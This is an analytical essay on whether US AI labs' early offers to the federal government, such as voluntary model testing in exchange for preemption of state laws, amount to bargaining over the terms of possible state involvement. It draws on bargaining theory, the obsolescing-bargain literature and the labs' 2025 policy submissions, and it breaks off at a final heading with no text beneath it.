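# Early cooperation by AI labs as bargaining over the terms of state involvement

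## The forms state involvement could take, and how the labs came to propose terms in 2025

A handful of American companies, known in the field as labs, develop the most capable AI models. The leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. All of them belong to private shareholders. Since 2025 several labs have offered the federal government access to new models for testing, help with classified work, cheap tools for agencies and even shares. Their requests have included relief from state AI laws, security clearances for staff and help getting power plants and data centers built.

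These exchanges can be read as bargaining, in which the labs expect the state to take a larger part in AI eventually and cooperate early to influence the form it takes. A more ordinary explanation is that the labs want revenue and lobby for favorable rules, as companies in most industries do. Telling the two apart requires some idea of what else the state might do, since a lab that volunteers for testing may be trying to prevent a law or a takeover, or may not be trying to prevent anything.

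### From partnership to nationalization

Most of the ways a state could involve itself in an AI lab fall into six forms. They differ in who owns the company, who decides what it builds, who pays, and which legal power the government needs.

| Form | Owner | Who decides what the company builds | Who bears the cost | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | Private shareholders | The company | Each side pays its own way | None; an agreement is enough |
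| Procurement | Private shareholders | The company, within what the contract specifies | The government, as customer | Federal purchasing law |
| Regulation | Private shareholders | The company, within limits set by law | Mostly the company | An act of Congress, or rules under an existing act |
| Compulsory orders | Private shareholders | The government, for the work it orders | The government pays for the work; the company's other customers wait | The Defense Production Act |
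| Minority shareholding | Private shareholders and the government | The company's board, on which the government may have a voice | Taxpayers if the government buys the shares; existing shareholders if the company gives them | Unsettled |
| Nationalization | The government | The government | Taxpayers | Probably a new act of Congress |

Partnership is the loosest of these, because either side can end it. The main ongoing example is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models with the companies' cooperation.

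Procurement gives the government more say, since a buyer can specify what it wants, but the seller can set conditions too. Rozenshtein recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon originally agreed to this.

Regulation binds a company whether or not it consents, but Congress has to pass a law or the executive branch has to find authority in an existing one. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report on their training runs, safety test results and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

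Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February 2026 with a harsher part of the same act. That part lets the president put the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders, and may let him make a company accept work it does not want. Rozenshtein considers the power to put government orders first well established and the rest largely untested.

A minority shareholding changes who owns a company and may also change who runs it. In mid-2025 the Defense Department announced that it was taking a 15 percent stake, worth $400 million, in the minerals company MP Materials. The administration has also taken stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel. Press (2026) points out in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* that the department has never publicly stated its legal basis, and argues that the two statutes it has mentioned probably do not supply one.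 The White House budget office had asked Congress for explicit authority, but Congress did not grant it.

The size of a stake is also a poor guide to control. Non-voting shares give the government money but little control, while a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions, can give it a great deal of control with almost no ownership. This distinction became relevant to the labs in mid-2026. Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) that President Trump had talked of giving the public a "partnership" in AI companies. Moon reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated government stakes of 5 percent.

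Full nationalization has less legal support than the other forms of state involvement. The Defense Production Act once let the government requisition property, but Press notes that Congress let that part expire in 1953 and repealed it in 2009. A takeover today would probably need a new statute, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a lab, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that current law matters less than it seems to, because a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite it or invoke emergency powers. That is plausible in a wartime emergency, but less so in an ordinary year, when the price alone would make Congress hesitate.

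These forms can also be combined. A company with a large defense contract, staff with security clearances, a government shareholder and a duty to submit its models for testing might remain legally private while officials make most of its important decisions. This is usually called soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* judges that the United States has not attempted a total takeover but is already on the soft path, and counts Biden's reporting rule as a step along it. That seems a loose use of the term, since many industries report to federal agencies without being called nationalized. The label fits better once the government can overrule a company about what to build or whom to sell to.

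### Why people around the labs expected the state to step in

The best-known forecast of a government takeover came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. He was on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, he says he was fired because he sought outside comments on a safety document and OpenAI treated that as a leak. He released a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*, on 4 June 2024, according to Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024).

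In its chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do more or less any cognitive work as well as people can. In his scenario, capabilities and revenue jump in 2025 and 2026. Then something frightens officials in Washington, such as a model helping novices make bioweapons or investigators finding Chinese spies inside the labs. By late 2026 or 2027, officials are asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, like the crash program that built the atomic bomb. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

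He expected this to look more like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than "literal nationalization", though he allowed that it might come to that. It might be a joint venture between the government, the labs and the big cloud companies, into which the labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). His model for this kind of consent was the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

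Aschenbrenner's main argument was the risk of theft. He thought that no private company could keep its model weights from Chinese intelligence without the state's help, and that this was nearly enough by itself to make a government project necessary. He also thought it reckless to let a chief executive or a nonprofit board command what would amount to the most powerful weapon in the world, and he doubted that startups racing one another would slow down when safety test results were ambiguous. He expected regulation to move too slowly to help.

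He called his main claim descriptive, but much of the chapter argues that a government project would be right as well as likely, and he was launching an AGI investment fund at the same time. Both are reasons to discount the claim somewhat. His evidence that others agreed is anecdotal. He had raised the idea with friends in San Francisco, and most of them had never considered it but found it obvious once they did. That is weak support for the forecast, but it is more useful as a hint of how the expectation spread through the small circle of people who staff the labs. The labs had not merged by December 2026, although the period his forecast covers runs until 2028.

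Five months after the essay, an official body made a similar proposal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, advises lawmakers each year on the security side of trade with China but has no power to fund its recommendations. All 12 members voted to approve its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which it delivered on 19 November 2024. The first recommendation was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and obtain it.

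Despite its name, the program the commission proposed was procurement backed by one compulsory power, and none of the listed actions called for the government to own a lab. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would use the compulsory power to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the top grade in the system that moves defense orders to the front of the queue. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the program "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", with the details left to the executive branch.

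Kuiken defended the analogy by saying that the bomb and the moon landing also came from contracts with industry. The comparison is imperfect. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner observes that private companies make components of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, whereas a contract program for AGI could easily leave the companies holding the finished system. Kuiken also did not base his case on a particular finding about Chinese progress. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning.

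The nuclear comparison is still used, and it has drawn critics. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Others want to go much further than the commission did. Ackerman (2026) called in October for an outright takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction.

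### The request for comments in 2025

Both the essay and the commission's report left the terms open. Aschenbrenner complained that almost no one had worked out how a government project would be organized, and the commission assigned that work to the executive branch. In early 2025 the new Trump administration asked the public, including companies, what federal AI policy should contain.

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). The order declared a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser 180 days to deliver an action plan. The same officials were to review all agency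 actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that stood in the way of the new policy, which the agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind.

The labs therefore faced a government that had dropped one set of rules and not yet written the next. This was an excellent time for a company to try to settle the form of state involvement early, but it was an equally good time for ordinary lobbying.

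The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), published on 6 February on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), invited anyone to send up to 15 pages by 15 March on any AI topic, from chips and energy to procurement, export controls and national defense. Under its terms, responses "are not offers" and the government could not accept one to form a binding contract. This is standard language from federal purchasing rules, but it matters if the responses are read as bargaining, because nothing a lab wrote committed either the lab or the government. Respondents also had to leave out confidential business information, since OSTP might publish whatever they sent, so a lab would have had to make any delicate offer another way.

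OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all responded, as a Just Security roundup of the submissions records.

- OpenAI sent a set of policy proposals on 13 March that, by OpenAI's own summary (2025), covered five areas and built on its Economic Blueprint, a policy paper from January; one of them paired voluntary partnership with relief from state laws.
- Anthropic sent a list of recommendations in six areas, which Anthropic opened with government testing of AI models for national security risks.
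- Google sent a broad policy comment that ranged from research funding and export controls to who should be liable when someone misuses a model.

Business associations, news publishers, think tanks and civil liberties groups also submitted comments, and the White House announced in April that it was publishing more than 10,000 of them. NITRD, the federal computing-research office that collected the comments, counted 10,068 after staff removed duplicates and responses that did not address the request.

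The 180 days ran out on 22 July 2025, and the administration released its plan the next day. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI, which it compares to the space race. The law firm Skadden, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), told its clients that the plan concentrated on deregulation, permitting, procurement and export controls. Those subjects overlap heavily with the labs' submissions, but this is weak evidence that the labs influenced the government, because the administration had chosen its direction before any of them wrote. The February request already listed procurement and export controls among its topics, and said one purpose of the plan was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private AI companies.

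## Why a company might settle terms with the state early

Most companies that want looser rules just ask for them. The labs also offered things in return, often before anyone forced them to, and bargaining theory may explain why. What each side gets from a deal depends on how it would fare without one, so a company that expects its position to weaken has a reason to settle now, provided the government will still honor the deal later.

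### Splitting the gains from a deal

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash set out the standard model of how much each of two parties should expect to get when both could gain by cooperating. He assumed that both are highly rational, know exactly what the other wants and bargain equally well. He then set some conditions for the outcome. The parties should not pass up a deal that both would prefer. If their positions are identical, their gains should be too. If they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they should still choose it when some of the other deals are removed.

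Nash proved that only one rule meets these conditions, whatever units the parties use to measure their satisfaction. They choose the deal that maximizes the product of their two gains. Each gain is the difference between what a party gets from the deal and what it would get with no deal, which is its disagreement point. When the parties are dividing money, this comes to an equal split of whatever the agreement adds. If an agreement is worth $V$ in total, and the firm and the state would get $d_F$ and $d_S$ without it, the firm receives

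$$x_F = d_F + \frac{V - d_F - d_S}{2}$$

and the state receives the rest.

The outcome of bargaining depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose an agreement between a lab and the government is worth 100, and that without one the government takes over the lab.

| Situation | State without a deal | Firm without a deal | What agreement adds | State's share | Firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
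| A takeover would work fairly well | 50 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| The state depends on the firm's staff, and many would quit | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| The state has its own capacity or other suppliers | 65 | 10 | 25 | 77.5 | 22.5 |

The takeover never happens in any of these cases, but the prospect of it still determines the terms of the deal. For each extra point the state could get on its own, the firm gets half a point less.

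In the table, a lab loses 17.5 by waiting to settle if it can get 40 today because the state needs its staff, but expects the state to find substitutes within a few years. A lab that expects the state to become more dependent on it should instead put off any lasting deal.

How much the state depends on a lab's staff is partly a factual question. jhallard argues that much of what keeps a lab at the frontier is knowledge held by a few researchers, who can move freely because California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and many of whom are too rich to stay for the salary. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, the government forces a lab to strip the safeguards from a model. Senior researchers leave, investors become alarmed, and officials end up in control of a company that has fallen behind. Meta's experience gives the scenario some support. Meta hired researchers from rival labs with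 pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and had still not caught up when jhallard wrote in 2026.

### What happens while the two sides disagree

Nash's 1950 model does not quite cover a takeover, because he restricted it to cases in which neither party can affect the other without the other's consent. In his 1953 version, each side first commits to a threat it will carry out if talks fail, and these threats determine the disagreement point. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, warn that the result means little unless the parties are bound to carry out their threats. If a takeover would leave the state worse off than continuing to negotiate, the firm can treat the threat as empty.

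Their survey also separates what the parties get during a stalemate from what either could get by walking away for good. The stalemate values set the split unless a party could get more by walking away than by bargaining. In that case, that party gets exactly its walk-away value and the other gets the remainder. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested this rule against the common practice of putting walk-away values straight into Nash's formula, and found that the rule predicted people's deals well in comparison.

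This matters for the last row of the table. Suppose a stalemate would still give the state 50 and the firm 10, and the state could get 65 only by dropping the firm for another supplier. Bargaining already gives the state 70, so its threat to switch is not credible and the split stays at 70 and 30. If switching were worth 75, the state would get 75 and the firm 25. The split of 77.5 and 22.5 applies only if the state receives its 65 while talks continue, as it might if it had its own models.

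A takeover, too, is usually more like walking away than like a stalemate. In an ordinary year, a lab that cannot agree with the government keeps selling to its commercial customers, and the government manages without a deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a deal is worth 100 in total and the stalemate is worth 40 to the lab and 20 to the state. Splitting the remaining 40 equally gives the lab 60 and the state 40. A takeover worth 50 to the state would then shift the split to 50 and 50, while a takeover worth 30 would not change it. On this version of the model, fear of nationalization should affect a lab's offers only if the lab thinks officials could get more from a takeover than from the deal they would otherwise reach.

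*Soft Nationalization* argues that merging the labs into one government project is unlikely on legal, political and practical grounds, and predicts that officials will gain influence gradually through many smaller measures. jhallard lists some of these, including pressure on chip suppliers, slower permits, and visa and clearance rules that favor cooperative companies. These measures make a stalemate worse for the lab, and they probably affect the labs' daily decisions more than the prospect of nationalization does.

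Impatience also weakens a side's bargaining position. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers and both dislike delay. When offers follow one another quickly, the sides divide the gain in inverse proportion to the rates at which they discount the future, so a firm three times as impatient as the state would get a quarter of the gain. Labs have good reason to hurry. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in Willison (2026), observes that labs recoup much of the cost of training a model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. Every week the government delays a release cuts into that period. A lab would therefore do better to agree on the terms of release before it has an expensive finished model waiting. Officials who fear losing a race with China are also in a hurry, which helps the labs.

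### When the money is already in the ground

The best-known theory of a company whose bargaining position weakens over time comes from mining and oil. The economist Raymond Vernon described this "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and Eden, Lenway and Schuler review its stages in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004). Before a multinational invests, it can go elsewhere, and it often has skills that the host country lacks, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has built a mine, it cannot move the mine. Local firms learn the business and become possible replacements. If the mine turns out to be more profitable than anyone expected, the original terms start to look too generous, and the government raises taxes, adds conditions or seizes the mine.

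When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in the country and got nothing. Theodore Moran, who studied the case, concluded that a company could protect itself by reducing its own exposure and by making it more damaging for the government to break the deal.

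The theory has held up less well outside natural resources. Eden and colleagues report that bargains with manufacturers, especially high-technology ones, mostly did not worsen for the company over time, because the host country kept wanting newer technology. In Mexico's car industry, the government was strongest at the start, when foreign carmakers wanted access to the market, and lost bargaining power as they built ties with local suppliers and customers.

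AI labs resemble both the mines and the car plants. Their data centers are much like mines, because they are expensive and immovable, and the government can reduce their value without seizing them. Ball notes that nobody would build a $100 billion data center to serve only customers the US government approves, so a government that can restrict a lab's customers has leverage over the lab. The labs' models are much less like mines. Schneier (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, points out that models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. A government that seized a model would soon own an outdated one and would still need people who could build the next.

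The labs also need the state's help before they have finished investing. *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, observes that private investors now fund AI on a scale that once required government money, but the planned data centers need much more electricity. This resembles the Mexican case in that the labs are weak while they wait for power and permits, and could grow stronger once federal agencies and large companies rely on their products. If the labs see their position this way, they should try to become indispensable quickly and put off negotiating the hardest terms.

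The main argument against waiting is that the labs are trying to automate their own research, which jhallard thinks could gradually remove their best protection. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers falls apart under pressure, but one run by 15 executives with largely automated research would be about as manageable as a defense contractor. The government might then get control just by waiting. jhallard admits that nobody knows how far automation will go, but a lab's leaders have unusually good information about it. If they expect to automate most research within a few years, they should want to settle the terms first.

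A lab's finances also affect its bargaining position. Schneier proposes that the United States turn OpenAI and Anthropic into national labs if they fail in the financial markets. A company close to failure would be left with almost nothing if talks with the state failed, so it would do better to bargain over a rescue well before it needs one.

### Promises that outlast an administration

A company gains nothing by settling early if the government can reopen the deal whenever it likes. Economists sometimes argue, following Ronald Coase, that parties who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient arrangement. Acemoglu explains in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that this fails in politics because no outside body is strong enough to hold people in power to their promises.

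The labs have seen that informal understandings with the state offer little protection. President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order after taking office, and in early 2026 the Pentagon tried to reopen the limits on military use in Anthropic's contract, even though the president had not changed since it was signed.

American courts offer a partial remedy. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators encouraged healthy institutions to take over failing ones by promising that they could count certain paper assets toward their required capital. Congress later changed the capital rules. The Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) held the government liable for breach of contract, though the government remained free to change the law. A lab could ask for a similar term requiring the government to compensate it if the rules changed. That requires an express contract,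 though, and a voluntary testing arrangement that either side can end doesn't provide this protection.

International investment agreements now also protect foreign investors from the renegotiations that were once easy for governments, according to Sauvant and Wells (2021) in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*. An American lab dealing with its own government cannot invoke such a treaty.

A lab can, however, structure the deal so that breaking it would hurt the government. The research on multinationals that Eden and colleagues review suggests methods such as releasing new technology in stages, finding allies who would suffer if the deal collapsed, and making the government a partner in the business. A government shareholding is one such partnership, since the government loses money if it damages a company it partly owns. This protection is weak, because a few billion dollars of shares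 would hardly restrain a president in a dispute over national security, and shares that carry a vote or a veto give the government a new way to interfere. A lab that trusts none of these protections should take its benefits early, as permits, power grid connections or cash.

### Restraint as a way to head off a law

A company can also influence the state's role without getting any promise from it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models an industry whose customers dislike its pollution. The companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The public sees this and decides whether to organize and press for a law. If the public organizes, both sides lobby, and the government sets a standard.

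Voluntary restraint works in this model because fighting for a law is expensive. Suppose, to simplify, that a law would be worth 10 to its supporters and that the campaign would cost them 4. They should be content with voluntary measures worth 6. The companies then meet a weaker standard than the law would have imposed and save the cost of fighting it. Under certain conditions the supporters are better off too, since they avoid the cost of the campaign.

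The effect depends on how hard it is for the public to organize. If it is very hard, no law is coming and the companies do nothing. If it is very easy, the companies may find that placating the opposition would take too many concessions, and fight instead. Companies that cannot coordinate also head off fewer laws, because each would like to free-ride, letting its rivals show the restraint while it benefits from the absence of a law.

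Maxwell and colleagues tested the main prediction on 17 toxic chemicals with no legal limits on their release. Total releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Companies released less, relative to the value of the goods they shipped, in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. This held after Maxwell and colleagues allowed for the possibility that pollution affects membership. States with many environmentalists also differ in other ways, so the result is only suggestive. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested the public's side of the theory with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less supportive of strict environmental rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

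This theory fits AI only in part. There are only a few leading labs, and the subject is technical enough that the public would find it hard to organize. But the theory depends on voluntary restraint binding the company, as it does when a manufacturer builds cleaner equipment into a plant, whereas a lab can quickly drop a testing program. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on their public actions because the 2023 pledges were voluntary. A lawmaker deciding whether a pledge makes a law unnecessary has much the same difficulty checking compliance.

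The companies in the model also ask for nothing in return for cleaning up, and the demand for a law fades once they do. The labs openly asked for concessions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes their submissions to the White House as pleas for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation. This explicit exchange looks more like a bargain with the government than an attempt to calm the public, although a lab could be doing both.

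### Several labs and one government

Nash's model has two parties, but the US government can choose among several labs. Binmore and colleagues discuss a seller with one item and two rival buyers. If the item is worth 100 to one buyer and 90 to the other, standard theory puts the price between 90 and 100, so the keener buyer keeps at most 10. If it is worth the same to both, the seller takes the entire gain. The government is in the seller's position whenever it needs only one partner and more than one lab would do. The comparison is rough, because the government can sign with several labs at once. Binmore and colleagues also stress that such results are very sensitive to who can negotiate with whom.

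Competition also gives each lab a reason to settle before the others do. jhallard expects the government to steer chips, money and favorable rules toward labs that are both highly capable and willing to do what it wants. A lab that resists might see a more cooperative competitor catch up with government help. The labs could all get better terms by holding out together, but any one of them would gain by settling on its own. The government has less bargaining power when one lab has something the others can't match, since an agency that needs the best model for cyberwarfare may have only one real supplier for a few months.

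### How bargaining would differ from ordinary lobbying

Some evidence, such as heavy spending on lobbyists, fits both explanations and so can't be used to choose between them. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal show in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* that a company whose investment is at the government's mercy has reason to influence politics by any means available, so a bargaining lab would lobby hard too. Appeals to national security also fit both explanations, since a technology company had prepared one years before anyone seriously discussed nationalizing an AI lab. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for Senate testimony in 2018 called American technology companies a key national asset and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

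The two explanations do lead to different expectations on five points.

1. If the labs are bargaining, they should tie particular offers to particular requests, and scale back an offer when the government refuses the request. A company that is only lobbying will keep asking for what it wants and keep cooperating wherever cooperation pays.

2. Offers should grow when officials threaten a lab's ownership or control, even if no contract or bill is in prospect. A lab that mainly wants revenue will make offers when there is something to sell, and a lab trying to head off a law will follow the progress of bills.

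3. Labs should give up money or speed to get terms that a later administration cannot easily undo, such as a statute or a contract with a compensation clause. Every lobbyist likes a durable rule, so the evidence lies in what a lab sacrifices to get one.

4. A lab's terms should depend on how easily the government could replace it. They should get worse after a competitor signs or an agency builds its own system, and better when the lab pulls ahead. If ordinary lobbying explains the terms, they should depend more on money and political connections.

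5. Labs should make some offers that bring in no business and surrender some control, such as letting officials delay a release or giving the government voting shares. Cheap subscriptions for federal agencies do not count, because software companies routinely discount their products to win large customers.

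## Relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation

In two documents, from January and March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the federal government that AI companies volunteer their models for federal testing in return for relief from state laws on the same kinds of risk. The relief would come through preemption, under which federal law overrides state law. Companies seldom put an offer and a request to government in the same sentence, so these documents are unusually direct evidence that a lab regarded its cooperation as something to trade.

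### How the exchange would have worked

*AI in America*, OpenAI's Economic Blueprint of 13 January 2025, contains the first version of this proposal. The government would create a "defined, voluntary pathway" for developers of large language models. Companies and officials would jointly design and run tests and share information, and federal experts who know about classified threats would help the companies. "In return, these companies would receive preemption from state-by-state regulations," OpenAI wrote, though only for the kinds of risk handled by the federal agencies involved.

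Under that limit, states could presumably have gone on regulating things like biased hiring software and chatbots that befriend children, because national security agencies don't deal with those. The agencies deal with the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

OpenAI compared its proposal to the help it said the federal government gave the early car industry by "preempting a state-by-state tangle of roads and rules". Since 1966, federal law has stopped states from setting their own safety standards for any aspect of a car's performance that a federal standard covers, but every carmaker must meet the federal standards. OpenAI proposed preempting state AI laws without making federal standards compulsory for AI companies.

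Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, repeated the offer in the company's AI Action Plan submission of 13 March (Lehane, 2025). Companies would give the government "learnings and access, where appropriate" in return for "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" that state legislators had introduced that year. Lehane called this kind of exchange a tradition but gave no example.

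The figure of 781 greatly overstates the problem that the requested relief would address. It counts AI-related proposals of every kind, and most bills in any legislature fail. The relief would cover only state rules "that focus on frontier model security" (frontier models are the most capable ones). Lehane's single example was SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024. No state had a law of that kind in March 2025, so OpenAI was seeking protection from rules that did not exist yet. This fits the idea that labs settle early, before their position worsens, although any trade association would also rather stop a law than repeal one.

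Companies would enter the program through a single "front door" in the Commerce Department, which would coordinate with the White House's AI adviser and bring in experts from the national security and economic agencies. Lehane suggested "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" for the job. The institute had no power to block a release, so a lab would be dealing with an office that could only advise it.

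Taking part would be "purely voluntary and optional". Officials would test models on secure federal premises, coordinate technical standards for safeguards, and give the labs classified intelligence about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and Chinese economic espionage. They would also check foreign models for back doors, which might help American labs compete with Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek.

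To attract companies, the government would offer an easier route to federal contracts, strong protection for any information they handed over, and lower barriers to their own national security work. The largest reward for taking part would be "liability protections including preemption". The word "including" allows for broader protection from lawsuits, which Lehane did not define.

Preemption normally displaces a state law for everyone it covers, but here only companies in the program would be exempt. A lab that stayed out would still have to follow California law. One that quit would presumably lose its exemption, which would give the government some leverage over participants. But Lehane did not explain what would count as taking part. A lab could perhaps qualify by handing over a model for testing a few days before release and ignoring the results.

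The main difficulty appears in a footnote to OpenAI's submission, where Lehane wrote, "Federal preemption over existing or prospective state laws will require an act of Congress." The submission went to a White House office. The executive branch could open the front door, arrange the tests and share the intelligence, but it could only ask Congress for preemption. The labs could provide their side of the exchange within weeks, but the officials who wanted the testing had no power to grant the main thing OpenAI wanted in return.

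The government also had some of what OpenAI was offering, because the AI Safety Institute had already signed testing agreements with labs. If the labs were going to keep testing without a deal, OpenAI's offer added little. The offer would have been worth much more if the labs had been ready to stop testing, but OpenAI did not threaten to stop.

### What the other labs asked for

Google also wanted preemption but offered nothing in exchange. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), which carries the same date as OpenAI's submission, Google asked the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". It called this "properly a federal prerogative", and a company that thinks it is asking the government to do its own job has no reason to offer anything in return.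 Google did favor working with officials on protocols for the national security risks of frontier systems, but it suggested this in a separate section on international policy and did not connect it to preemption.

Google's wording is also broader than OpenAI's, because a state law on privacy or discrimination can "affect" a frontier model without concerning its security. On liability, Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Google's view that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users".

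Meta spent most of its submission defending open models, whose weights anyone can download, against possible export controls, according to Platformer, which got the submission from Meta. The company also wanted President Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted material is fair use. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* adds that Meta warned of higher compliance costs from fragmented state rules. Neither account mentions an offer of testing. Meta's main concern was federal rules, which relief from state laws would not have addressed.

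By contrast, Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the institute's agreements with the labs, but did not ask for relief from state laws in exchange. It wrote that developers like itself "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. The government would first need the staff and computing facilities to produce and judge that evidence.

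Anthropic also cited its own product as evidence, telling the administration that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at some tasks that support biological weapons development. A compulsory testing rule would also have suited Anthropic commercially, since it already did such testing and its competitors would have had to do the same. Even so, Anthropic was inviting a duty it could not later drop, whereas OpenAI wanted an exemption in return for voluntary cooperation.

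Many companies outside the frontier labs also asked for preemption. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) lists IBM, and PYMNTS lists Uber and JPMorgan Chase. Just Security lists the Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large American companies. Uber and JPMorgan Chase wanted preemption because they disliked having to follow many sets of rules, not because they were trying to prevent nationalization. The labs disliked having to follow many sets of rules too. Wanting preemption is therefore ordinary lobbying, and only OpenAI's offer of voluntary cooperation in return for it looks like bargaining.

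### Whether OpenAI was offering enough

Critics thought OpenAI offered far too little in return for relief from state laws. David Robusto reviewed the Blueprint within days of its release for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Robusto wrote in *Star-Spangled AI* that OpenAI "concedes very little" yet asks for "total preemption" of the states' safety rules. Robusto noted that two years earlier OpenAI had been stressing the need for government oversight, and took the change as an attempt to please the incoming administration.

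"Total" overstates the request, which was limited to national security risks. Robusto also liked several of the proposals, including closer contact between developers and the national security agencies. The complaint about concessions is more accurate, since OpenAI accepted no rule in the whole exchange that anyone could enforce against it.

*On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the plan as a "fully optional safe harbor", meaning that a company could use the program as a defense against every other requirement and ignore it whenever it became inconvenient. Mowshowitz also notes that the tests were supposed to support the companies' own safeguards, not to determine whether a model was fit for release. In his view, OpenAI was requesting "less than zero" federal safety regulation, because the federal government would impose nothing itself and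 stop the states from acting.

This goes slightly too far. Officials who test a dangerous model learn something even if they cannot block it, and they might then ask Congress for that power. Voluntary access was also the only kind available in early 2025, because Biden's reporting rule was gone. But the information would have gone to officials with less power to act on it than a state attorney general who had a safety law to enforce.

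Mowshowitz accepted that a common standard would be desirable, and the case for one does not depend on OpenAI's version. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the executive order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025, argued that fifty sets of rules are harder to follow than one, especially for start-ups, and that some states in effect regulate what happens outside their borders. Lehane had also argued that state laws put American developers at a disadvantage in the race with China, because they are easier to enforce against American developers than against Chinese ones.

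California's frontier safety law, enacted in September 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the argument that state laws burden start-ups is weak where frontier safety is concerned. The argument that AI crosses state borders is stronger. A lab trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a large state with strict rules can in practice set them for the whole country, and voters elsewhere have no say. Engineered pathogens can also spread across state lines, and most of the people who know the classified details of such threats work for the federal government.

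These are good reasons for a federal rule, but they are less persuasive as reasons for OpenAI's proposal, which was to exempt some companies from state rules without imposing a federal duty instead.

### The Senate vote and the executive order

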